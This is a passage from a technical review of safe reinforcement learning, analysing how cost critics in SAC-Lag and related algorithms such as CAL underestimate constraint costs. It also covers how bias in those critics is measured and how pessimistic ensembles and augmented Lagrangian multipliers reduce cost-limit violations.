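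If the critic's estimates drive the multiplier, it falls to zero because no estimate exceeds 1, and the robot always cuts past the hazard, incurring twice the budgeted cost. If measured cost drives the multiplier, it rises until it reaches 10, where cutting past scores 10 − 10 × 1 = 0, the same as staying put. The robot then divides its time equally between cutting past and staying put, which lowers its cost to 2.5 and its reward to 5. It stays within the limit but loses 43% of the reward it could have earned, and no value of λ will make it go around the hazard.

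If the critic estimated the cost of cutting past at 0.5, below that of going round, and the robot could not stay put, the measured cost would not correct the policy at all. Each increase in λ would add to the dangerous route's advantage over going round, so the measured cost would stay at 5 and λ would keep rising for as long as the critic's error lasted.

In one part of SGPC, Liu and colleagues also use measured cost to correct the critic's estimates directly. The algorithm takes the critic's error to be its average estimate over a batch minus the average discounted cost of the current epoch. This works to the extent that the error is the same everywhere, and they explicitly assume that the error variance is close to zero. They call the correction a heuristic, partly because the states in a batch and those in the epoch's episodes have different amounts of time left.

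### Which signal published algorithms use

*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) defines SAC-Lag with a multiplier driven by the critic. Its own algorithm, Worst-Case SAC, replaces the critic's mean with its CVaR, the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, in both the actor and the multiplier. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) extends the method and treats SAC-Lag as the special case in which that fraction is 100%. Both papers convert the episode limit to the discounted scale before comparing it with the critic's estimate.

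The table sets these beside the other algorithms:

| Algorithm | Signal for the multiplier | Cost estimate in the actor |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag, as usually defined | Critic's mean | Critic's mean |
| SAC-Lag in the OmniSafe library | Critic's mean in the published equation, which doesn't settle what the code does | Critic's mean |
| Worst-Case SAC | Critic's CVaR | Critic's CVaR |
| CAL | Pessimistic estimate from an ensemble | Same pessimistic estimate |
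| SGPC | Critic's mean at an adjusted action | Critic's mean at the original and adjusted actions |
| SL-SAC | Measured CVaR of recent episodes | Critic's CVaR |
| C-OPAC² | Measured mean of the latest epoch | Critic's differences between actions |

All of these methods use a critic to train the actor, so errors that differ between actions can affect any of them. Worst-Case SAC and CAL update the multiplier using an estimate above the critic's mean, which can offset an underestimate, but the update still depends on the critic. At a worst fraction of 10%, the Gaussian version of Worst-Case SAC adds 1.755 estimated standard deviations to the mean. An error of −0.8 in the mean still lowers this estimate by 0.8, and an error in the standard deviation changes it by 1.755 times the error.

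SGPC picks a small adjustment to the actor's action from 16 or 64 candidates to reduce the estimated violation, then uses the estimate at the adjusted action in the equation for the multiplier λ. Picking the adjustment selects for low estimates again, which can lower this estimate further. The correction from measured cost applies to the choice of adjustment but not to the equation for λ, so a uniform error still affects λ.

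The name SAC-Lag doesn't identify the signal, since Simsir and colleagues use measured cost in their baseline. Liu and colleagues give the critic-driven equation as a general description, but their experiments run the implementation in OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. Two papers can therefore report SAC-Lag results from algorithms that would respond quite differently to the same critic error, and a high measured cost may have a different cause in each.

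### Which errors correct themselves

Overestimated reward and underestimated cost both draw the policy towards the actions they affect, so new data tend to correct them. When an action has both errors, their effects on its score add up. With λ = 2, if an action's reward estimate is 0.5 too high and its cost estimate is 0.8 too low, its score is 0.5 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.1 too high.

Cost errors usually take longer to correct than reward errors. In the Safety Gym tasks that Wu and colleagues use, the robot earns reward for any progress towards its goal, so an action that earns less than predicted shows up within a step or two. The robot incurs a cost only when it hits an obstacle or presses the wrong button. If a short cut leads to a collision one time in twenty, there is a 36% chance that the first twenty attempts record no cost, in which case the critic will have learned from them that the short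 cut is safe.

The price of correction differs too. Correcting an overestimated reward costs the agent some reward, but correcting an underestimated cost may take a collision.

New data also correct the critic one action at a time. Once the estimated cost of one action has risen, the policy can move to another whose cost is still underestimated. Even if each error is short-lived, the average error over the actions the policy currently takes can stay negative throughout training. A critic-driven multiplier responds to that average, so the policy can keep exceeding its cost limit even though the data keep correcting the critic.

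Overestimated costs can last much longer. If the critic assigns a high cost to a safe corridor, the robot stays away. The multiplier λ falls while its signal is below the limit, so the overestimate counts for less, and the reward at the far end of the corridor may eventually attract the robot. This doesn't help if a critic-driven multiplier gets a signal that is too high everywhere, as with the +0.8 error under a limit of 5. The lost reward may also go unnoticed, since people can't tell from a policy that keeps to its limit and earns a moderate reward that a better one exists.

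An agent that learns from a fixed dataset cannot run episodes to correct its critic or to measure cost for a multiplier. Guo and colleagues therefore overestimate cost on purpose. They add a term to the cost critic's training loss that raises its estimates for the policy's own actions, and they compare an upper estimate from an ensemble with the budget. They accept that this narrows the range of policies the agent can choose from.

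### Why the minimum of two critics is the wrong rule for cost

SAC and TD3 use the smaller of two reward estimates to limit overestimation. This can make the estimate too low, but Markowitz and colleagues note that Fujimoto and colleagues considered underestimation less harmful than overestimation, because the policy avoids underestimated actions and so doesn't spread their errors.

With cost, the policy favors actions with low estimates, so the same rule of taking the smaller estimate adds to the bias it is meant to remove. Suppose two cost critics have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The smaller estimate is too low by 0.28 on average, before the policy selects any action. Bootstrapping then compounds the underestimate. Errors with a standard deviation of just 0.014 would lower the target by 0.008 at every next state, enough to produce the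 uniform error of −0.8 and a resting point of 33 per episode.

The cautious rule is to use whichever estimate makes the action look worse, which is the smaller one for reward and the larger one for cost. An implementation that reused its reward-critic code for cost would wrongly take the smaller estimate and still run without an error message.

Taking the minimum of two value estimates is cautious about cost only when each estimate combines reward and cost. A lower combined value can then mean less reward or more cost, so the minimum guards against optimism about either. Markowitz and colleagues used such combined estimates to compare SAC and TD3 with their own unconstrained algorithm on 24 combinations of robot, task, obstacles and penalty. SAC and TD3 tended to put more weight on avoiding costs early in training, and they typically collected reward well only when they came close to ignoring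 costs. The paper attributes this to errors in the value estimates that affect the reward and cost terms unequally. The results are consistent with an overly pessimistic critic, but they don't show that the minimum is the cause, because the algorithms differ in other ways.

Worst-Case SAC, CAL, SGPC and SL-SAC all keep separate critics for reward and cost, and take the minimum of two estimates only for reward. The Gaussian version of Worst-Case SAC has two cost networks, but one predicts the mean and the other the variance, so they don't estimate the same quantity. In CAL, each cost critic computes its target from its own lagging copy. CAL adds pessimism only afterwards, in the signal used to update the actor and the multiplier, so the pessimism doesn't compound through the targets. Taking the larger of two cost estimates inside the target would let it compound. With errors of standard deviation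 0.5, this would raise the target by 0.28 at every next state, and the policy would then avoid the actions whose data could bring the estimates back down.

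## Measurements of estimated against actual cost during training

In a simulator, researchers can check a cost critic directly. They pause training, run the current policy for many episodes and average the discounted cost it incurs. Subtracting this average from the critic's estimate gives the estimation bias, which is negative when the critic predicts too little cost. Repeating the check at intervals produces a bias curve for the whole of training. Three papers with such curves differ in what they measured:

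| | Wu and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | SAC-Lag | CPO and PID Lagrangian | Five off-policy methods with modified cost critics |
| Type of learning | Off-policy | On-policy | Off-policy |
| Tasks | Two | Several | Five navigation tasks |
| Source of actual cost | 100 episodes per check | 1,000 episodes per check | Recorded evaluation episodes |
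| States compared | Not specified | "Various states" | Not specified |
| Reported result | Severe underestimation | Consistent, significant underestimation during training | Underestimation early in training |

Only the SAC-Lag curves show an off-policy cost critic without any correction, and they cover just two tasks.

Gao and colleagues tested two on-policy algorithms that enforce the cost limit in different ways. CPO restricts each policy update to a small step that should keep the cost within the limit. PID Lagrangian uses a multiplier set from the current violation, the accumulated violation and the rate at which the violation is changing. The critic's estimates were too low for both algorithms. The check ran 1,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, so it could use up to a million steps, a tenth of the ten million that each algorithm had for training.

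Li and colleagues trained each method with ten random seeds on PointGoal2, PointButton2, CarButton1, CarButton2 and PointPush1, with a cost limit of 10 per episode. Early in training, the critics underestimated cost, and the policies exceeded the limit both while collecting data and in tests. Every critic they compared had some correction, such as an ensemble or a prediction of the whole cost distribution. The curves therefore show that early underestimation can persist despite a correction, but not how large it would be in plain SAC-Lag.

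### How large a gap matters

All three papers plot the gap between estimated and actual cost but do not state its size in the text. Words such as "severe" are hard to interpret because the same numerical gap can matter much more on one task than on another.

Dividing the gap between estimated and actual cost by the discounted budget would make the curves easier to compare, because the same bias matters more when the budget is small. In the navigation tasks of Li and colleagues, which last 400 steps and use a discount factor of 0.975, the limit of 10 per episode converts to a discounted budget of 1.0, so a bias of −0.5 is half the budget. With a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the budget is 2.5 and the same bias is a fifth of it. In the version of Hopper that Wu and colleagues use, the cost at every step is the robot's speed. A robot moving at a steady speed of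 1 has a discounted cost of about 100, so a bias of −0.5 would hardly matter unless the policy were very close to its limit.

The measured cost is also uncertain, especially when costs are rare and come in bursts. Suppose each episode of 1,000 steps contains 25 consecutive costly steps, starting at a random time. The discounted cost from the start of the episode averages 2.3, but its standard deviation is 4.5 because early costs count for far more than late ones. An average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 0.45, or 18% of a budget of 2.5. With 1,000 episodes, it falls to 0.14.

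This noise makes a single check unreliable, but it raises the measurement about as often as it lowers it, so it can't explain a curve that stays below zero over many consecutive checks.

### Comparing the same states and horizons

A systematic error can arise if the estimate and the measured cost refer to different states. During training, the critic's estimate is usually averaged over a batch of stored states, which can come from any point in an episode, whereas the discounted cost of a test episode is normally counted from its first state. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their correction term has the same mismatch.

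The mismatch can make a perfect critic look badly biased. Suppose a robot starts far from the hazards, incurs no cost for 100 steps, and then incurs 25 units at an even rate over the remaining 900. Its true discounted cost is 1.0 at the start but averages 2.4 over all the states of the episode. Comparing the critic's average prediction over all states with the true cost at the start would show an overestimate of 1.4, although every prediction was correct.

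If all 25 units were instead spread evenly over the first 100 steps, the true discounted cost would be 15.8 at the start and would average 0.9 over the episode. The same comparison would then show an underestimate of 14.9, even though the critic is again perfect.

Wu and colleagues average the discounted cost of whole episodes, but don't specify which states the critic's estimate covers. If the estimate also comes from initial states, the comparison is fair but doesn't measure errors later in the episode. If it comes from stored states, the critic probably underestimates cost by more than the curves show. Costs are usually lower at the start of an episode than later on, because a robot that starts at rest has little speed to penalise and a navigation robot needs time to reach a hazard, so even a perfect critic would appear to overestimate.

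The stored states could also distort the result in the other direction. If early policies hardly moved, the buffer would contain many states far from any hazard, where even a perfect critic would predict little cost, and these states would lower the average estimate.

Measuring both estimated and actual cost on the states of the test episodes avoids the problem. For each state, the experimenter compares the critic's estimate for the action taken with the discounted cost that followed. States near the end of an episode need to be left out because the episode stops before all their future cost has arrived, whereas the critic usually estimates cost as if the task continued. At a discount factor of 0.99, leaving out the last 300 steps means that the recorded costs cover at least 95% of the discounted horizon for every remaining state. Li and colleagues calculate bias from the critics' outputs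 and the recorded evaluation episodes, which would allow this kind of matching.

The estimated and measured costs must also be for the same policy. SAC-Lag's critic predicts the cost of continuing to sample actions from the policy, but researchers often test the policy using its average action instead. If that makes the robot steadier near hazards, the measured cost is lower than the cost the critic was trained to predict, and the critic's underestimation looks smaller than it is.

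Gao and colleagues normalise costs to keep training stable, but they don't describe how they handled this when they measured the bias. A critic trained on rescaled costs would seem to make large errors unless its output were converted back to the original units. A missing conversion could affect the reported size of the gap, and possibly its direction.

### Underestimation in on-policy methods

Gao and colleagues' results suggest that underestimation also occurs in methods that don't learn from stored data. These results are harder to explain than the SAC-Lag results because the paper's theory doesn't closely match the algorithms in its experiments.

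The theory concerns a critic Q_c(s, a) whose estimates the policy minimises by changing the action. The experiments use V_c(s), which predicts the future cost of a state without taking an action as input. It is trained on cost totals from episodes that the current policy has just produced. Because V_c(s) has no gradient with respect to the action, the policy can't use it to find actions with underestimated costs the way a SAC-Lag policy does with its critic.

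The policy can still favour actions that lead to states whose costs the critic underestimates. To judge an action, these algorithms calculate its advantage, which is how much its outcome differed from the critic's prediction for the state. The calculation blends observed costs with the critic's predictions for later states. With the paper's discount of 0.99 and blending parameter of 0.95, the prediction for the next state has a weight of only 0.05, compared with 0.99 in SAC-Lag's bootstrapped target.

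The predictions for all later states have a combined weight of about 0.83. One underestimated state therefore has little influence on the policy, but a large region of underestimated states could still lead the policy toward it. Exploitation is possible in an on-policy method, but only through errors that persist over many steps.

Two simpler causes could also produce a negative gap. A new network tends to start with estimates near zero, which is too low wherever the true cost is high. Gao and colleagues similarly note in an appendix that a random initial value is likely to be too low in a high-cost region. The critic may also lag behind the policy, in which case it underestimates the cost while the agent is learning to run faster and its cost is rising, then overestimates it once the policy becomes safer and its cost falls.

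Lag therefore does not explain a gap that stays negative while costs fall. The paper describes the underestimation as consistent, which suggests more than a brief delay, but the uncertainty about normalised costs makes the cause hard to identify.

### What off-policy learning adds

Off-policy learning could worsen underestimation through the mismatch between stored and current behaviour that Wu and colleagues blame. SAC-Lag's policy can also exploit an error in the critic's estimate for a single action, because the policy is trained directly on the critic's gradient. Both effects are plausible, but the bias curves don't show how much either contributes. The SAC-Lag and on-policy curves come from different papers, with different critics and training budgets, so the difference between them can't be attributed to stored data.

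A better comparison would evaluate both kinds of critic on the same policies. An experimenter could save the policy at regular intervals during a SAC-Lag run, then train a second critic for each saved policy using only new episodes from that policy. Both critics would then estimate the same quantity. If the SAC-Lag critic's estimates were too low by 0.8 and the second critic's by 0.2 at the same states, training on new episodes would have removed three quarters of the error. The error would shrink partly because the data were new and partly because no policy had been optimised against the second critic. Training a third critic on the stored data after freezing the policy would help separate these effects.

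### Exploitation or failure to learn a sparse cost

A negative gap doesn't prove that the policy has exploited the critic. The critic may simply not have learned about the cost yet.

At the start of training, a critic that predicts nearly zero everywhere has a bias roughly equal to minus the true cost. If the first policy incurs 100 units of cost per episode, spread evenly over 1,000 steps, its discounted cost is about 10, so the bias is about −10 before the policy has had time to exploit the critic's errors. Because the critic predicts almost no cost for any action, the policy chooses the actions with the most reward, some of which lead through hazards. It can therefore exceed the cost limit without seeking out underestimated actions.

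Li and colleagues' results from early in training fit this account. They report that policies on the navigation tasks start out in the unsafe region, and they attribute the early underestimation to sparse costs. If each costly step incurs 1 unit, a policy at their limit incurs a cost at 2.5% of its steps. A random batch of 256 of its transitions would contain about six costly ones, and the critic must learn the cost of every earlier state from those.

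Bootstrapping adds a delay even if the network fits its targets immediately. In these experiments, the target network moves 0.5% of the way towards the live network at every second update, so it lags by about 400 updates. Each step back in time adds the same lag, so a cost 40 steps ahead, about the critic's effective horizon at a discount of 0.975, takes about 16,000 updates to affect the estimate fully. At one update per step, that is 40 episodes. Scarce examples and slow fitting can extend this delay considerably, so a long period of underestimation isn't enough to show that the policy is exploiting the critic.

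Wu and colleagues found a related difference between Hopper and PointButton2, although they measured a pessimistic cost estimate rather than the one used in plain SAC-Lag. Their estimate was the average of several critics plus a margin that grew with the critics' disagreement. It was above the measured cost early in training on Hopper, as intended, but not on PointButton2, which they attribute to the sparsity of the cost.

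Hopper's cost is its speed, so nearly every transition gives the critic information about cost. In PointButton2, most transitions have zero cost. If all the critics still predict almost no cost, their predictions are also similar, so the margin adds little. The comparison only weakly supports the sparse-cost explanation, because the two tasks also differ in the robot, the scale of the cost and the number of critics.

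Sparse cost alone could not explain an estimate far below zero, because costs are never negative and a critic that had learned nothing would stay near zero. A policy that keeps minimising an estimate with no lower bound could drive it that low, but bootstrapping can also make a critic diverge.

The shape of the curve also gives some evidence of what causes the gap. If the critic has not yet learned the cost, the gap should be largest at the start, shrink as costly examples accumulate, and be smaller on tasks where every step has a cost. If the policy is exploiting the critic, the gap can open later, after the critic has become reasonably accurate, and should widen when the multiplier gives more weight to the cost estimate.

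One cause can also follow the other. A critic learns to predict a high cost for some hazards before others. The policy then avoids those hazards and moves towards the ones the critic still underestimates. A gap between estimated and actual cost can therefore begin as a failure to learn and persist because of how the policy responds.

### A test that separates the two explanations

The direct way to distinguish exploitation from a general failure to learn is to compare the critic's error at the policy's actions with its error at other actions in the same states. If the policy is exploiting the critic, the critic should underestimate cost more for the actions the policy favours, whereas a general failure to learn should produce similar errors for all actions.

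Suppose several actions in a state each have a true cost of 2.5. If the critic estimates 1.7 for the policy's action but its estimates for the others average 2.5, the policy has settled on an action whose cost the critic underestimates. If the critic estimates 0.2 for all of them, it hasn't learned that the state is dangerous.

An experimenter could run the test as follows:

1. Freeze the policy and the critic, and save the simulator's state at 100 points along the policy's own path.
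2. At each point, draw one action from the policy and nine alternatives, some close to the policy's action and some further away.
3. Reset the simulator, take the chosen action, and then follow the frozen policy for 300 steps.
4. Repeat this 20 times for each action, average the discounted cost and subtract it from the critic's estimate.

This takes six million simulated steps for one checkpoint. That is feasible in a fast simulator but not on a physical robot, which can't return to exactly the same state and would have to incur the harm each time.

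The test for exploitation can give a positive result even when the critic has learned nothing. Suppose the critic predicts zero cost for every action. The policy takes a rewarding short cut with a true cost of 3, while the alternatives have an average true cost of 1. The critic's error is −3 at the policy's action and averages −1 at the others, even though differences in estimated cost did not influence the choice. The comparison should therefore use actions with similar true costs.

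The test should also account for reward. A policy may choose an underestimated action because its reward is high, and would have chosen it even if the cost estimate had been accurate. Repeating the test with a policy trained at λ = 0, which ignores the cost critic, would show how often a policy chooses underestimated actions without any pressure to lower the cost estimate.

One way to check for exploitation without extra simulation is to train a second cost critic on the same batches, with different initial weights and its own target network, but never use it to update the policy or the multiplier. Both critics have the same gaps in their data, but the policy optimises against only the first. If the first critic's estimates for the policy's actions are consistently lower than the second's over many runs, the policy is exploiting errors specific to the first critic. The check would miss any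 exploitation of errors that both critics share, so it gives a lower bound on the effect.

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report comparing the policy's actions with alternatives in the same states, and the critic that Gao and colleagues measured can't distinguish between actions. In the closest experiment described so far, Voelcker and colleagues compared a reward critic's errors at stored actions with its errors at the current policy's actions. Repeating this experiment with a cost critic, and recording the sign of each error as well as its size, would provide most of the data needed for the test.

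## Experiments with pessimistic ensembles of cost critics

The simplest remedy for an underestimated cost is to train a second cost critic and use the larger estimate. In the earlier example, ten actions each have a true cost of 2.5, and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the policy picks the action with the lowest estimate from one critic, that estimate averages 1.73. If the policy instead minimises the larger of two independent critics' estimates, the average rises to 2.16, which removes more than half of the bias.

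### Where to use the larger estimate

An algorithm can use the larger estimate in the training target:

y_c = c + γ max(Q_c1, Q_c2)(s′, a′)

Both critics then learn deliberately high values. If their estimates differed enough to add the earlier excess of 0.28 at every next state, the total excess would approach 28 at a discount of 0.99, compared with a budget of 2.5. Critics that share a target tend to give similar estimates where they have data, so the actual excess should be much smaller, but it is hard to predict.

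The other option is to train each critic on its own estimate and use the larger estimate only in the actor's loss, as λ max(Q_c1, Q_c2)(s, a). The excess of 0.28 then enters only once. Taking the maximum also steers the policy away from actions on which the critics disagree. If λ is adjusted based on measured cost, it compensates for the higher overall level of the estimates, and this steering is the only effect that remains.

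Published algorithms and code differ in how they use a second cost critic. *IL-SOAR* (2025), an imitation learning paper, takes the maximum of the two estimates in the training target, and notes that TD3 takes the minimum because it maximises reward rather than minimising cost. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) also trains two cost critics, but uses the smaller estimate in the target "to prevent overestimation". These critics help to judge how dangerous a state is, so using the smaller estimate lowers the estimated danger. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites overestimation as the reason for using two reward critics and two cost critics, although a policy that avoids estimated cost tends to produce underestimates of cost.

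Shared code can cause the same confusion. FSRL, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, has a twin-critic class whose prediction function returns the smaller of two estimates. The library's SAC-Lag agent uses this class for both its reward and cost critics, so any step that uses the function's main output for cost gets the less cautious estimate.

The SAC-Lag code in OmniSafe (2023) uses the smaller of two reward estimates but only one cost estimate, so it takes no maximum over cost critics. It updates the multiplier from the measured cost of episodes, a detail the library's published equation left open. FSRL does the same because its developers found that updating the multiplier off-policy may perform poorly, according to its *fast safe rl* page. In both libraries, a uniform error in the cost critic should therefore not cause lasting violations.

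### How CAL estimates cost

CAL (Conservative Augmented Lagrangian), the algorithm that Wu and colleagues built on SAC, uses more than two critics and an adjustable degree of pessimism. It trains an ensemble of E cost critics, four on the locomotion tasks and six on the navigation tasks. The critics have the same architecture and learn from the same data, and they differ only in their initial weights. CAL then computes:

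pessimistic estimate = mean of the E estimates + k × their standard deviation

Suppose six critics estimate the cost of an action at 1.6, 1.9, 2.1, 2.2, 2.4 and 3.0. Their mean is 2.2 and their standard deviation is 0.44. With k = 0.5, the value used on nearly all the tasks, the estimate is 2.42, just under a budget of 2.5. With k = 2, it is 3.07, well over budget.

Taking the larger of two estimates is a special case of this formula, with two critics and k = 1, because the standard deviation of two numbers is half the gap between them. At k = 0.5, the formula gives a value halfway between the mean and the larger estimate.

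The standard deviation of the critics' predictions is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Critics should make similar predictions where the buffer holds many similar transitions, because they are all fitted to the same data, but where it holds few, each network extrapolates from its own initial weights and the predictions spread out. Random outcomes do not by themselves cause disagreement. If an action leads to a collision half the time, well-trained critics will all predict the same average cost.

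CAL does not use this estimate in the training targets, so each critic still learns from its own lagging copy. This helps preserve the disagreement between critics, because a difference between two critics at the next state carries back to earlier states, whereas a shared target would pull their estimates together.

In the ten-action example, the benefit depends heavily on whether the critics make the same mistakes. The table gives the average value of the lowest estimate among the ten actions, when every action has a true cost of 2.5. These figures are calculations for an idealised case with normally distributed errors, not published results. In the last column, any two critics' errors on the same action have a correlation of 0.75.

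| Estimate that the policy minimises | Independent critics | Correlated critics |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Larger of two | 2.16 | 1.90 |
| Mean of six (k = 0) | 2.19 | 1.82 |
| Mean of six, k = 0.5 | 2.39 | 1.92 |
| Mean of six, k = 2 | 2.85 | 2.22 |

When the critics' errors are independent, averaging alone removes more than half of the bias because the errors partly cancel. Adding a margin of k = 0.5 removes most of the rest, while k = 2 overestimates the cost. When the errors are correlated, averaging helps little, and even k = 2 leaves an underestimate. The right k therefore depends on how correlated the errors are, which cannot be determined from how much the critics disagree.

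### The corrected multiplier

A margin makes the policy more cautious, but the policy and the multiplier still oscillate. The multiplier rises for as long as the estimated cost is above the limit, so it peaks when the policy gets back within the limit. It then pushes cost down much further than necessary and falls for a long time, eventually letting the policy exceed the limit again.

CAL adds a second penalty to the usual objective, a technique called the augmented Lagrangian. Let g be the average pessimistic estimate minus the limit on the critic's scale. While λ + κg is positive, the policy maximises:

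E[Q̂_r] − λg − (κ/2)g²

Otherwise it maximises estimated reward alone. The constant κ sets the strength of the second penalty. (The paper calls it c, which here already stands for cost.) The slope of the two penalties with respect to g is λ + κg, so in the actor's update the weight on cost becomes:

corrected multiplier = max(0, λ + κg)

Suppose λ is 3, κ is 10 and the budget is 2.5. If the average pessimistic estimate is 2.7, the weight on cost immediately rises to 5. If the estimate is 2.3, the weight drops to 1, and at 2.1 it drops to 0. Without the correction, the weight would stay near 3 in all three cases until many small updates had moved λ.

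Wu and colleagues prove that a large enough κ damps oscillations near a locally optimal policy. They define an "energy", the squared speed at which the policy changes plus half the squared speed at which λ changes, and show that it falls steadily near such a policy. They also show that, under standard conditions, the extra penalty doesn't move the local optima. The proof treats the estimated reward and cost as fixed functions of the policy, but the critics also keep changing during training. The proof doesn't give a value for κ, and Wu and colleagues raised it from its usual 10 to 100 on Ant and to 1,000 on HalfCheetah and Humanoid.

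The correction also affects the margin. A policy that oscillates less keeps visiting the same region, so the buffer fills with data from there. The critics fit this data more accurately and disagree less, which shrinks the margin and lets the policy use more of its cost budget. In Wu and colleagues' experiments on Hopper and PointButton2, the ensemble's standard deviation fell towards zero during training, and the pessimistic estimate approached the measured cost.

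That result supports their explanation, at least on two tasks. The comparison with measured cost shows that these critics became more accurate. Falling disagreement alone would not be sufficient evidence of this, since critics can also converge on a wrong value.

### Comparisons with other algorithms

Wu and colleagues tested CAL on five navigation tasks and four speed-limited locomotion tasks, with six random seeds each. They compared it with three off-policy methods:

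- SAC-PIDLag, which is SAC-Lag with a PID-controlled multiplier.
- Worst-Case SAC, set to consider the worst 10% of outcomes.
- CVPO (constrained variational policy optimisation), which uses an intermediate policy to loosen the link between the policy and multiplier updates.

The runs lasted between 100,000 and 500,000 steps. With this little data, CAL did significantly better than all three on every task.

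The comparison also included five on-policy methods, each trained for five million steps. CAL's reward was comparable to that of the best on-policy method on each task, although interior-point policy optimisation (IPO) earned more on several navigation tasks. None of the on-policy methods stayed within the cost limit on every task. CAL used far fewer samples than they did and broke the limit less during training.

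CAL had one advantage unrelated to its cost estimates. It made 20 updates per environment step on most tasks, and up to 40 on HalfCheetah, while the other off-policy methods mostly kept their lower default rates. To check whether this explained the results, Wu and colleagues ran CAL and the other off-policy methods on Hopper and PointButton2 at 1, 10 and 20 updates per step. More updates raised the other methods' rewards but didn't help them stay within the cost limit.

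This result is consistent with the policy exploiting errors in the critic. Extra updates give a policy more chances to find actions whose costs the critic underestimates, much as Voelcker and colleagues found for overestimated rewards. A pessimistic estimate should leave fewer such actions to find. The test did not measure critic error at each rate, so it doesn't confirm this explanation.

### What the ablations isolate

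Comparisons between algorithms change many things at once, so the ablations of CAL, in which Wu and colleagues varied one setting at a time, are more informative about the cost critic. They tested k at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 on Hopper, PointButton2 and CarButton1. A larger k generally lowered the cost during training and in tests, but too large a k limited reward.

With k = 0, which removes the margin, CAL violated the limit far more often, and on PointButton2 and CarButton1 it never reached a policy that stayed within the limit. This version still averaged the ensemble's estimates and used the corrected multiplier, but these were not enough on those tasks. If the six critics had made independent errors, averaging alone should have removed more than half of the selection bias, so the failure suggests that much of their error was shared.

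This is good evidence that raising the cost estimate reduces violations, but weaker evidence that the critic's bias caused them, because any extra caution lowers cost. In the ten-action example, six independent critics with k = 0.5 add an average margin of 0.22, which on average is equivalent to lowering the limit from 25 to about 23 per episode. None of the ablations includes a run with k = 0 and a suitably lower limit. If such a run matched CAL, uniform caution would explain the result. If CAL still did better, the likely reason would be that its margin is larger for actions on which the critics disagree.

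Wu and colleagues varied κ from 0 to 1,000. Higher values reduced oscillation but made reward grow more slowly. At κ = 0, oscillations were severe enough to hurt both reward and safety. In a separate comparison, CAL with k = 0.5 violated the limit much less than a version with a far larger k but no corrected multiplier. Much of CAL's safety therefore comes from steadier training, in addition to the pessimistic estimate.

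The size of the ensemble mattered less. Larger ensembles generally led to lower costs, but the benefit was modest on Hopper and PointButton2 and clearer on CarButton2, a harder task. More critics make the standard deviation a more reliable measure of disagreement, but they can't correct an error they all share.

### The advertising trial

CAL has also run outside a simulator, on a commercial advertising platform that bids for slots on behalf of advertisers. Each advertiser sets a target return on investment, the revenue from its advertisements divided by what it pays. The policy scales each bid by a weight between 0.5 and 1.5. The objective is to maximise total payments while giving every advertiser its target return.

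The trial covered 204.8 million bids from 47,244 advertisers over four weeks. The platform updated its policy only between weeks, using stored data. Bad cost estimates matter more here because a policy that exploits an error keeps doing so for a week before new data can correct it. Wu and colleagues switched each advertiser among policies trained by the different algorithms to make the comparison fairer.

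The table gives payments and then the rate at which returns missed their targets. CUP (constrained update projection) is one of the on-policy methods from the earlier tests.

| Algorithm | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-Case SAC | 270.23; 30.43% | 96.38; 25.51% | 0; 22.57% | 25.61; 22.70% |
| CVPO | 374.38; 31.66% | 92.23; 23.44% | 25.20; 21.38% | 51.06; 20.52% |
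| CUP | 433.33; 31.86% | 116.89; 22.63% | 59.47; 20.88% | 95.80; 19.50% |
| SAC-PIDLag | 367.82; 32.30% | 105.12; 25.77% | 29.71; 23.12% | 58.22; 23.07% |
| CAL | 656.31; 30.55% | 372.51; 23.04% | 208.65; 18.15% | 226.37; 17.26% |

CAL had the highest payments every week and the lowest violation rate in weeks 3 and 4, so it didn't achieve its lower rate by giving up reward. The sizes of the payment gaps are harder to interpret because the paper normalises payments to protect commercial data, and the zero for Worst-Case SAC suggests that the lowest value became the zero point. If so, the ranking is reliable but ratios between payments are not.

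In the final week, CAL still missed the target return about one time in six. It improved on the alternatives by 2 to 6 percentage points but was still far from satisfying every advertiser's constraint. One likely reason is that the published algorithm has a single multiplier that depends on an average over a batch, so some advertisers can fall short while others exceed their targets and keep the average acceptable. Estimating that average pessimistically does not guarantee that each advertiser's constraint is met.

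The violation rate also fell under every other algorithm, by 12.4 points for CUP compared with 13.3 for CAL, so features unique to CAL can't explain most of the improvement over the four weeks. The trial did not measure critic error. The cost in the trial is the negative of the revenue from a bid, and the multiplier responds to the ratio of estimated payments to estimated revenue. This setup differs enough from the benchmark tasks that the trial provides evidence about CAL as a whole, but little about underestimated costs.

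### What excess pessimism costs

Wu and colleagues accept the main objection to a pessimistic estimate, which is that it rules out good policies. If the estimate is never below the true cost, it rules out every policy that breaks the limit, but also some that meet it.

As with any overestimate, the loss is greatest under tight limits. If the ensemble's mean is exactly right and the margin is 0.22, the policy settles at a cost of about 23 per episode under a limit of 25. Under a limit of 5, it settles at about 2.8, leaving over 40% of the allowance unused.

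Experiments with reward critics show that this kind of pessimism can reduce performance. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) replaced the smaller of SAC's two reward estimates with their mean or their maximum. Agents with small policy networks often performed better with this change, and on some tasks they beat a full-sized agent that used the minimum. *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the minimum "very coarse" because it can turn an overestimate into an underestimate. The paper improved TD3 by blending each critic's own target with the minimum and adjusting the blend during training.

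A version for cost would blend each critic's own estimate with the maximum. CAL's k is a similar control but stays fixed throughout a run. Markowitz and colleagues doubt that any such correction will exactly balance a critic's tendency to err. The ten-action example shows why, since the same k = 2 overestimates cost by 0.35 with independent critics and underestimates it by 0.28 with correlated ones.

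These reward experiments had no cost limit, so they don't show that CAL should be less cautious. Losing some reward to avoid violations may be acceptable, especially where a violation injures someone.

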